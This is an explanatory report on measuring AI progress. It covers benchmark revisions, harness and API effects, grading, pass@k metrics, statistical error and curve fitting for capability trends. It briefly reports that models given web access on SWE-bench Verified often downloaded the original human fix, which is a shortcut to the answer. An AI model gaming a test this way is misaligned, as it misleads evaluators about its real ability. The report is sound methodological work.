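On small benchmarks, missing problems can matter much more. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors cut off 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem solved. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been 19%. Epoch had similar trouble with DeepSeek-V3.2 on Tiers 1–3, but it drew 100 problems at random and retried until every attempt finished. Using a sample made the score less precise, with a standard error of up to 5 points, but random selection did not favour easy or hard problems.

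### The tests that replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI now reports scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems. When it searched for memorised solutions there, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Terminal-Bench is also commonly used to test agents, though its tasks go beyond fixing bugs.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, sets a higher standard for a solution, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change. That depends on style and scope as well as on whether the code works. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and its grading has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure coding ability.

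FrontierCode has versions and subsets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a set of 150 tasks, of which the hardest 100 form a subset called Main. Each score is an average over five attempts, graded against a weighted checklist. An attempt that fails any essential item gets zero. Cognition also publishes a simple pass rate. With two task sets and two ways of scoring, "the FrontierCode 1.1 score" could mean any of four numbers.

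Cognition's public leaderboard now shows FrontierCode 2.0, which Epoch lists separately from version 1.1. A forecast about SWE-bench Verified does not apply directly to either version, because FrontierCode uses different tasks and a stricter standard.

### Joining two versions

To compare scores across a revision, an analyst needs some models with scores on both versions. The FrontierMath results show why.

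| Model | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 88% |

A line from GPT-5.5's April score to Fable 5's June score would show a gain of 53 points in two months. With both models scored on version 2, the gap is 13 points, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain comes from the change in how Epoch or OpenAI tested GPT-5.5. The Decoder's headline uses the 13-point gap, but its article also compares Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 "as recently as early 2026", months before version 2 existed. If that older score is from version 1, the corrections account for part of the difference.

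A sound method has four steps:

1. Choose several older models, from weak to strong, and run them on the new version.
2. Keep the harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts the same as in the original runs.
3. Publish both scores for every model in the overlap.
4. Draw a separate line for each version, and measure any trend within one version at a time.

GPT-5.5's scores show why one model is not enough and why settings matter. Its 35.4% on version 1 corresponds to 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Version 2 removed seven of these and corrected 12 of the remaining 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 removed or corrected problems on version 1 and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 29 out of 41, or 71%. The rest of the rise to about 75% must come from luck or different settings.

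Terminal-Bench's developers did a fuller comparison after finding faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The instructions for the query-optimize task, for example, specified one database language, but the tests required another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* reports the results for 19 agents on version 2.0 and on version 2.1, which contains the fixes. Scores rose by up to 12 points, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. That corresponds to agents typically moving one or two places in the ranking.

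So a claim about which agents are broadly stronger would probably still hold after the revision, but a claim about which agent ranks first might not. Adding a fixed number of points to the old scores won't convert them, because the agents gained different amounts. If newer models gain more from the corrections than older ones do, progress will look faster on the new version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that model rankings on FrontierMath version 2 are similar to those on version 1, but the rate of progress could still differ between the two versions.

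### When old models are no longer available

The overlap method fails if nobody can run the old models. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview for developers that July. The model had scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, and outsiders can no longer run it on SWE-bench Pro or under Epoch's 2026 method. If many early models are gone, the new version can cover only the recent part of a trend. METR had this problem when it moved from TH1 to TH1.1, two successive versions of the task suite behind its time horizons.

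Cost limits how many models have scores on both versions, even when the models remain available. On the Princeton leaderboard, one run of Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 problems cost $478. At the same cost per problem, a run on all 500 would cost about $4,800, and running 20 such models would cost nearly $100,000. Evaluators therefore rerun only some models. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* includes an announcement that Epoch had added version 2 scores for some "notable models", including recent Claude Opus models. A selection that favours recent and successful models provides little evidence of how the revision would have changed older scores.

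Saved answers can sometimes make a rerun unnecessary. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five model settings gained credit. In the other, the problem's wording was wrong, so the old answers were useless and Epoch had to run models again, which it did only for those that had scored above 10%.

Another way to include a withdrawn model is to compare it with newer ones on only the unchanged tasks, using its old task-by-task results. Terminal-Bench 2.1 left 61 of the 89 tasks unchanged. For a model that solves half the tasks, using only those 61 raises the standard error from 5.3 to 6.4 points. The comparison also leaves out whatever skills the 28 changed tasks tested. It is possible only if the evaluator published or kept the results for each task.

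## How a score is produced

Two evaluators can use the same version of a benchmark and still get different scores for the same model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the six-month rise on SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI described as a slowdown.

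### The prompt and the connection to the model

Evaluators often write their own code to run even a simple benchmark. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA Diamond and found that they differed in their instructions to the model and in their default temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. OpenAI maintains two of the four programs, one with a default temperature of 0.5 and the other with 1.0.

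Epoch tested the effect of prompt and temperature by running OpenAI's gpt-oss model with several of each, always at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the 198 questions. That difference was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings. The experiment can't rule out an effect of a few points, but it gives no reason to think the prompt explains a large gap between two reasoning models on a multiple-choice test.

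The connection to the model can matter more. Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and many companies besides the developer host open models. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each time, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned errors when they received too many requests, and others cut answers short. Amazon's service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Because the newest models are the latest points on a trend line, a hosting fault that lowers their scores could be mistaken for a slowdown in progress.

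Epoch also cites a 23-point gap between two APIs on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user. The figure comes from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, whose M2 model reasons between its actions. M2 scored 87 on the Tau² version of the test when its earlier reasoning was sent back to it with each request, and 64 when it wasn't. The widely used Chat Completions API does not send the reasoning back, so the model has to continue without its earlier plans. On SWE-bench Verified, losing the reasoning lowered M2's score by only 2.2 points. MiniMax sells access to M2 and recommends its own API, so it has an interest in this result. But its API also offers an OpenAI-compatible format that does pass the reasoning back, which suggests that evaluators should check what the model receives, whichever company's format they use.

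### The harness and its tools

Tools can change what a test measures. Grok 4 reportedly scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, and 38.6% with tools such as code execution and web search. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* also reports 44.4% for a version that uses several AI agents. Web access can also let a model look up the answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified with web access, and 71% of the attempts downloaded the original human fix. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.

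In 2025, switching harnesses seemed to have a very large effect on scores. Epoch AI reported differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain found a wider gap for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% in their harness and, according to DeepSeek, 57.6% in one called Agentless. Some models often failed to call the tools in Brand and Denain's harness correctly, which ended the attempt. Part of such a gap therefore reflects how familiar a model is with the harness's tools.

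Liu and Han object that almost all earlier comparisons ran each model once in each harness, so nobody could separate the effect of the harness from luck. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and then reran each model with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. On a set of 445 tasks, they could show that the difference between harnesses was at most 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. On 45 harder tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning a model in the same harness.

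They also found two large exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, and many of its responses there hit the output limit, after which OpenCode did not let the model continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the harder tasks, so the effect of switching harnesses can depend on the model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Two models' scores barely changed across three harnesses, while a third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of them. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. It had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Using more tokens doesn't always raise the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding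 Agents* (2026) cites a Terminal-Bench 2.0 result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% using 257 million input tokens in one harness and 57.8% using 4 million in another.

Small tests make harness effects look bigger than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400 on 15 tau-bench tasks, a loss of four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

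### Effort, limits and machines

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 short prompts that most people can solve, many of them about images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% right at low reasoning effort and 91.7% at its maximum, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97% at both settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored one point above Neon when both used their highest setting and two points below when both used "low". Those gaps are small enough to be luck, but they show how a ranking can depend on the effort level.

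Matching effort labels does not make a comparison equal. Neon averaged 787 tokens of reasoning per answer at "low", while Astra averaged 204 at "xhigh". Companies count tokens differently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Some rankings don't match the labels at all. Luu notes in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* that the headline ranking of Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, uses "max" effort for Anthropic's models and "xhigh" for OpenAI's.

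A token limit can undo the benefit of high effort. According to Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but several hosts allow fewer. Limits may do less harm on long coding tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that the median failed attempt wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so a moderate limit would mostly stop attempts that were going to fail.

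The memory and processing power available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings. The strictest stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a statistically significant difference.

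When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, the share of attempts that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that no longer crashed failed anyway. When Anthropic removed the cap, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Without the cap, the model could use methods that it couldn't have used before, which made the test easier.

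One task, bn-fit-modify, requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install several large data-science packages, and on a small machine they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A small machine therefore favours models that use less memory, and which model scores highest may depend on the memory limit, which few charts show. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

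### Errors and graders

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat attempts that crash. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 500 succeed and 58 crash. Its score is 50% if the crashes count as failures and 53.1% if the evaluator drops them. Anthropic's results suggest that dropping them can inflate the score, because most of the crashed attempts would probably have failed anyway. Repeating the crashed attempts avoids both inflating the score and penalizing the model for crashes. Epoch AI normally does this for the scores it publishes, but when it compared hosts, it allowed three retries and then counted the error against the host.

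The grader matters most when the task has no short correct answer. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each answer with a key or a short list of criteria. When a different model audited the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. On Senior SWE-Bench, a language model also grades whether a solution is "tasteful". Luu had a coding agent regrade two models' published solutions ten times with the same grading model, and the verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of solutions graded tasteful fell by more than half for both models.

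The same benchmark also fails any solution at least twice as long as the reference. On one task the reference has 61 lines, so a 121-line solution passed, but a 122-line solution would have failed. On another, the reference changes a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 failed that task with what looked to Luu like the same change, spread over several lines for readability.

Automatic tests grade more consistently than language models, but they can be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from those projects and would have turned down many that passed the tests. A benchmark graded by maintainers would therefore give models lower scores for the same work.

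### One attempt or several

Even with every setting fixed, evaluators can summarise repeated attempts in different ways. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The table shows four metrics for k attempts, with values for p = 0.6 and k = 8. C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of k.

| Metric | Counts as a success if | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
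| pass@1 | A single attempt is right | p | 60% |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is right | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.9% |
| Majority vote, or cons@k | The most common of k answers is right | Sum of C(k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ over all i above k/2 | 71% |
| pass^k | All k attempts are right | pᵏ | 1.7% |

The majority-vote formula assumes only one possible wrong answer, and the 71% counts half of the four–four ties as correct. Voting works much better when wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win a vote of 64. If a wrong answer is the model's most common answer, more votes make the result worse.

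The pass@k metric is relevant when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt. Voting needs no checker, but it needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers better than code. pass^k is relevant when every failure is serious, as with an agent that handles payments unsupervised.

A model's pass@1 score on a benchmark does not determine its pass@8 or pass^8 score. If pass@1 is 60%, the model might have a 60% chance of solving each task, in which case pass@8 is 99.9% and pass^8 is 1.7%. Or it might always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case both are 60%.

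Evaluators therefore have to estimate these metrics task by task. If a model gets c of n attempts right on a task, Kelly and colleagues estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k). The first is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success, and the second is the chance that all k are successes. With four successes in six attempts, pass^4 is 1/15, or 6.7%. The simpler calculation, (4/6)⁴, gives 19.8%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

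The 544 prompts form 136 families of four similar prompts, and each prompt was run six times. The strictest metric is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 successes in a row. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on this metric. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict metric.

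The two models also fail differently. If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed 16 times in a row only 70% of the time, but it actually did so 92.4% of the time. Its pass@4 score was only 0.1 points above its pass@1 score, so it nearly always failed on the same few prompts, and most families contained none of them. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model never solved and half from prompts it solved only sometimes. These failure rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed.

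How errors are handled also has a larger effect on strict metrics. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

The best-known dispute over mixed metrics concerns Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI reported a score of 93.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and labelled it cons@64, meaning a vote over 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the other figures.

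| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing xAI's scores from 64 attempts with OpenAI's score from one. On single attempts, OpenAI's o3-mini was ahead of both Grok models. The choice of metric also changes which of xAI's own models looks better. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix found this claim only partly accurate. OpenAI had given its older model, o1, a score based on a vote across multiple attempts, to show that its new model could beat it with a single attempt. This put OpenAI's new model at a disadvantage, while xAI's comparison favoured the product xAI was launching.

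Publishing several metrics together makes this kind of mistake easier to spot. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs Senior SWE-Bench, shows pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 side by side for each model.

### A shared harness or the best harness for each model

An evaluator can compare models fairly on an agentic benchmark either by running them all in one shared harness or by running each in the harness that suits it best. Liu and Han's results on their 45 harder tasks show how much this choice can affect a score. Each cell gives the number of tasks solved in two runs. The results for these two models are complete, although another model lost a task to a technical fault in one of its OpenCode runs.

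| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24, 23 | 23, 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 21, 20 | 26, 24 |
| OpenCode | 27, 27 | 21, 24 |

HY4-Preview leads in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek leads in OpenCode, and they tie in Claude Code. With each model in its best harness, DeepSeek is ahead by two tasks. Some of this is luck, since a test with 45 tasks would detect even a 12-point difference at most about half the time.

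A shared harness supports claims such as "model B solves more of these tasks than model A when both have the same tools". It is also useful for measuring trends, because a rise in scores can't come from better harnesses. However, it may suit some models better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across harnesses, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The values ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research results. Both estimates are imprecise, but where agreement is as low as 0.15, a ranking from one harness is weak evidence about the models themselves. The paper recommends testing the same models in several harnesses.

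Giving each model its best harness supports claims about what AI systems could do at a given date, such as "by December, some available system could solve 70% of these tasks". Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for this purpose, but warns that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result, so the evaluator should first use separate tasks to choose each model's harness.

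A trend in best scores combines progress in models with progress in harnesses. Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 70% in a year. If last year's model scores 58% in this year's harness, 8 points of the rise came from the harness and 12 from the new model. Without a run of the old model in the new harness, the trend only supports claims about the model and harness together.

### What to look for beside a score

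*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require each entry to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and an environment hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the files the test runs on). The experiments above give reasons to ask for more. The table lists what an analyst should look for, with an invented example of a complete entry for a coding benchmark.

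| Disclosure | Example of a complete entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name, at "high" reasoning effort |
| Tasks | Version 2.1, all 89 tasks, with the environment hash |
| Prompt and sampling | Full prompt published, temperature 1.0 |
| Harness and tools | mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, command line only, no internet |
| Limits | 2 million tokens and 3 hours per attempt |
| Machine | 4 GB of memory guaranteed, attempt stopped at 12 GB |
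| Access | Developer's own API, 1–3 December 2026, earlier reasoning sent back |
| Metric | pass@1 over six attempts per task, with pass@4 and pass^4 |
| Errors | Crashes repeated, refusals and cut-off answers counted as failures, number of each |
| Grader | The benchmark's own tests, or the grading model's version and prompt |
| Reruns and cost | Score of each full run, tokens and dollars per task |

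Few published scores come with all of this, but some evaluators provide much of it. Vals AI shows the harness, cost, tokens and time beside each score on its SWE-bench Verified list. On that list, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% at $1.29 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 96.4% at $0.10. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents the hardware and describes a check on the whole set-up. Before testing other models, CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool and reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported. A match like that makes a serious fault in the set-up unlikely, even if some settings remain unknown. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on an agentic coding benchmark when there is neither a match nor full documentation.

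## When a rise in scores is a trend

Suppose an evaluator keeps every setting the same, and a new model scores 84% on a test where last year's model scored 80%. The gain may be progress or luck. Even if it is progress, two scores can't show whether progress is speeding up. With more scores, the answer still depends on the scale and on the trend line an analyst fits.

### Sampling error

A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), of 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval is 80% ± 5.6 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both scores are near 80%, this is about 4.0 points and the 95% margin is about ±7.9 points, so a 4-point rise is well within the margin.

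*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, so even a score on a fixed list has sampling error. Someone who cares only about these 198 questions can ignore that error, but it matters for claims about scientific ability because they cover the whole pool.

The rest of the luck comes from variation in the model's answers. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question K times divides this part of the variance by K. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't reduce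 the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

Miller also calculates the smallest difference a test can reliably detect, meaning 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. With 198 questions and fairly typical assumptions, that difference is 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 970 questions, even if the models' answers involved no luck.

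### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models usually take the same test, which makes the comparison more precise. If the older model solves 158 of 198 questions and the newer one solves 168, the score rises by 5.1 points. The margin of error would be ±7.5 points if the two scores were independent, but questions that both models solve or both fail don't contribute to the rise. If, out of n questions, only the newer model solves b and only the older one solves c, the rise is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

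If the newer model gains 12 questions and loses 2, the margin is ±3.6 points, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If it gains 20 and loses 10, the margin is ±5.4, and luck remains plausible. The headline scores are the same in both cases, so only the question-by-question results can distinguish them. When those are unavailable, an analyst who knows the correlation r between the two models' results can calculate the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B). For two scores near 80%, the margin is ±7.9 if r = 0 and ±5.6 if r = 0.5.

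When questions are related, the usual formula understates a score's standard error. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 questions each asked in ten languages. Miller found that the usual formula gave one model a standard error of 0.86 points, while a formula that allows for the grouping gave 1.62, so the test is about as informative as 700 unrelated questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. SWE-bench Verified may have a milder form of this problem, since nearly half its tasks come from Django.

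Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the published one.

### The best of many scores

The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the model's true ability, because the top-scoring model usually had good luck. If every new model had a true ability of 80% on GPQA Diamond and their errors were independent, the expected record would be 84.4% after ten models, 85.3% after twenty and 86.1% after forty. A chart of records would rise even though no model was better than any other, and it would rise faster if companies released models more often.

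When models answer the same questions, some of the luck affects all their scores equally and doesn't change the gaps between them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the record after ten models is too high by about 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 if the errors are independent. Retesting the record-holder, ideally on new questions, and using only the second score removes the bias.

Comparing many models also produces false alarms. Six models make 15 pairs. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that a claim about their ranking is sound only if the analysis pairs the models' results on each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

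### The vertical scale

Even when a rise is clearly more than luck, its size depends on the scale used to measure it. If the best score on a benchmark goes from 50% to 75% and then to 90% in successive years, the yearly gain falls from 25 to 15 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), the gain is about 1.1 both times.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success | Gain in log-odds |
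|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| 3 | 90% | 15 | 9 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

Progress has slowed in percentage points, but the log-odds have risen at a constant rate. If they keep rising at that rate, next year's score will be 96.4%, a gain of only 6.4 points.

Real scores show the same dependence on scale. In 2025, Epoch AI plotted percentage scores on five benchmarks and concluded that growth in capabilities showed no sign of slowing. Its GPQA Diamond scores include 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023, 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025, each the best in the table at its release. The yearly rate of improvement between the second and third of these models was 1.6 times the rate between the first and second in percentage points, and 2.0 times in log-odds. If the scores are first rescaled so that guessing (25%) counts as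 zero, the log-odds ratio is only 1.3. Improvement sped up on all three scales, but the rate doubled only in log-odds without rescaling.

### Whether any scale has real units

Lizka objects to reading slopes off benchmarks because designers choose the tasks, so a point at one level may represent more ability than a point at another. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) develops this into an argument against every current measure. To say that progress is speeding up, we need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each unit is the same amount of the thing measured. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but nobody would say they are 50% better.

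Lewis distinguishes two steps, from the score to the skill tested and from that skill to the ability people care about. For sprinting, both steps are easy, and a runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is half as fast. In football, running speed also has good units, and faster players are better on average, but doubling a player's speed would not double their football ability.

The proposed remedies mostly fix the first step. Log-odds have a real meaning, as do Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. In terms of odds, someone who scores 6 out of 10 does 2.25 times as well as someone who scores 4 out of 10. As Lewis points out, this ratio measures success at answering questions, and it would still be strange to call the first person 2.25 times better at maths.

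Combining many benchmarks avoids floors and ceilings, but the analyst still has to assume how ability translates into scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assumed an S-shaped curve on every benchmark. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shape). A rise from 50% to 75% to 90% is steady progress on the S-shaped curve but a slowdown on the straight line, and they could not tell from their data which was right.

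Lizka is more comfortable with natural quantities such as METR's time horizon, which is measured in minutes of human work. But Lewis notes that METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress. On a logarithmic scale it is about 1.3 doublings, which is more believable, but then the analyst has chosen the scale because its result seems believable.

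Measures in natural units also depend on how they are defined. METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people. Under that definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months under METR's definition over the same period. Lewis tentatively suggests that money is the least bad measure, though revenue totals also have problems.

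Some claims stay true under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. These include claims about rankings and dates, which is why Lizka accepts benchmarks for measuring how many months one group of models lags another. They also include comparisons of speed over the same range of scores. If one company's models took a year to go from 50% to 75% and another's took six months, the second company was faster over that range on any such scale.

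Sudden changes of speed also depend less on the choice of scale than gradual ones. If y(t) is the score at time t and f is a smooth rescaling, the slope on the new scale is f′(y) × y′(t). The score is nearly the same just before and just after a sudden bend, so f′(y) cancels when we divide one slope by the other, and a sudden doubling of speed is a doubling on every smooth scale. In a gradual speed-up, the scores before and after are far apart, so f′(y) may not cancel. In practice, it cancels only approximately even for a sudden bend, because analysts need many months of data on each side to measure the slopes, and the score changes over those months.

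### How the fitted line depends on the analyst

The start date can change a slope a lot. In Epoch AI's table, the ECI record rose 10.5 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Starting from GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 gives 16.9 points a year, and starting eleven days later, from the next record-holder, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gives 14.6. GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that the record rose by less than a point over the next eleven months, and a trend that starts with GPT-4 includes that flat period.

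A moving baseline can hide an acceleration. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every two years, and each year an analyst compares the latest twelve months with the twelve before. The ratio will always be about 1.4, so an alarm set to go off at a ratio of 2 never will, even though the rate rises eightfold in six years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a fixed time frame for this reason. It fits a separate trend for each company, and notes that one could instead fit a single trend to the whole industry's frontier models.

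The choice of curve matters most for forecasts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, which METR had described as growing exponentially. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so their fit implies that growth was already slowing. The two groups disagree partly because they measured errors differently. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so a 20% miss counts far more on a two-hour horizon than on a two-minute one, and the latest few models largely determine the curve.

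Later data contradict that curve. It is steepest around June 2025, when the best horizons were between 91 and 110 minutes. An S-shaped curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts above that, at 5.3 hours. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its forecasts stay close to the exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, so Opus 4.6 is no evidence against it. Testing this model with METR's current tasks would be difficult, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

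A good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three curves to the record scores on several benchmarks and compares them using AIC, a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the straight line scored 43.5 and the two S-shaped curves scored 44.3 and 45.0. The straight line had the best AIC even though it must eventually predict scores above 100%. With only ten record scores, a difference of 0.8 is also far too small to choose between the top two curves.

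### Epoch AI's acceleration study

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, avoided this weakness by judging curves on their predictions. Its four metrics were:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from TH1.1
- a maths index built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock competition called OTIS Mock AIME, with extra results from the site MathArena
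- an index built from WeirdML V2

For each metric, Epoch compared eight curves, where t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump, a new rate or both for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | At most one change of rate |
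| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, p > 1 | A speed-up that depends on p |
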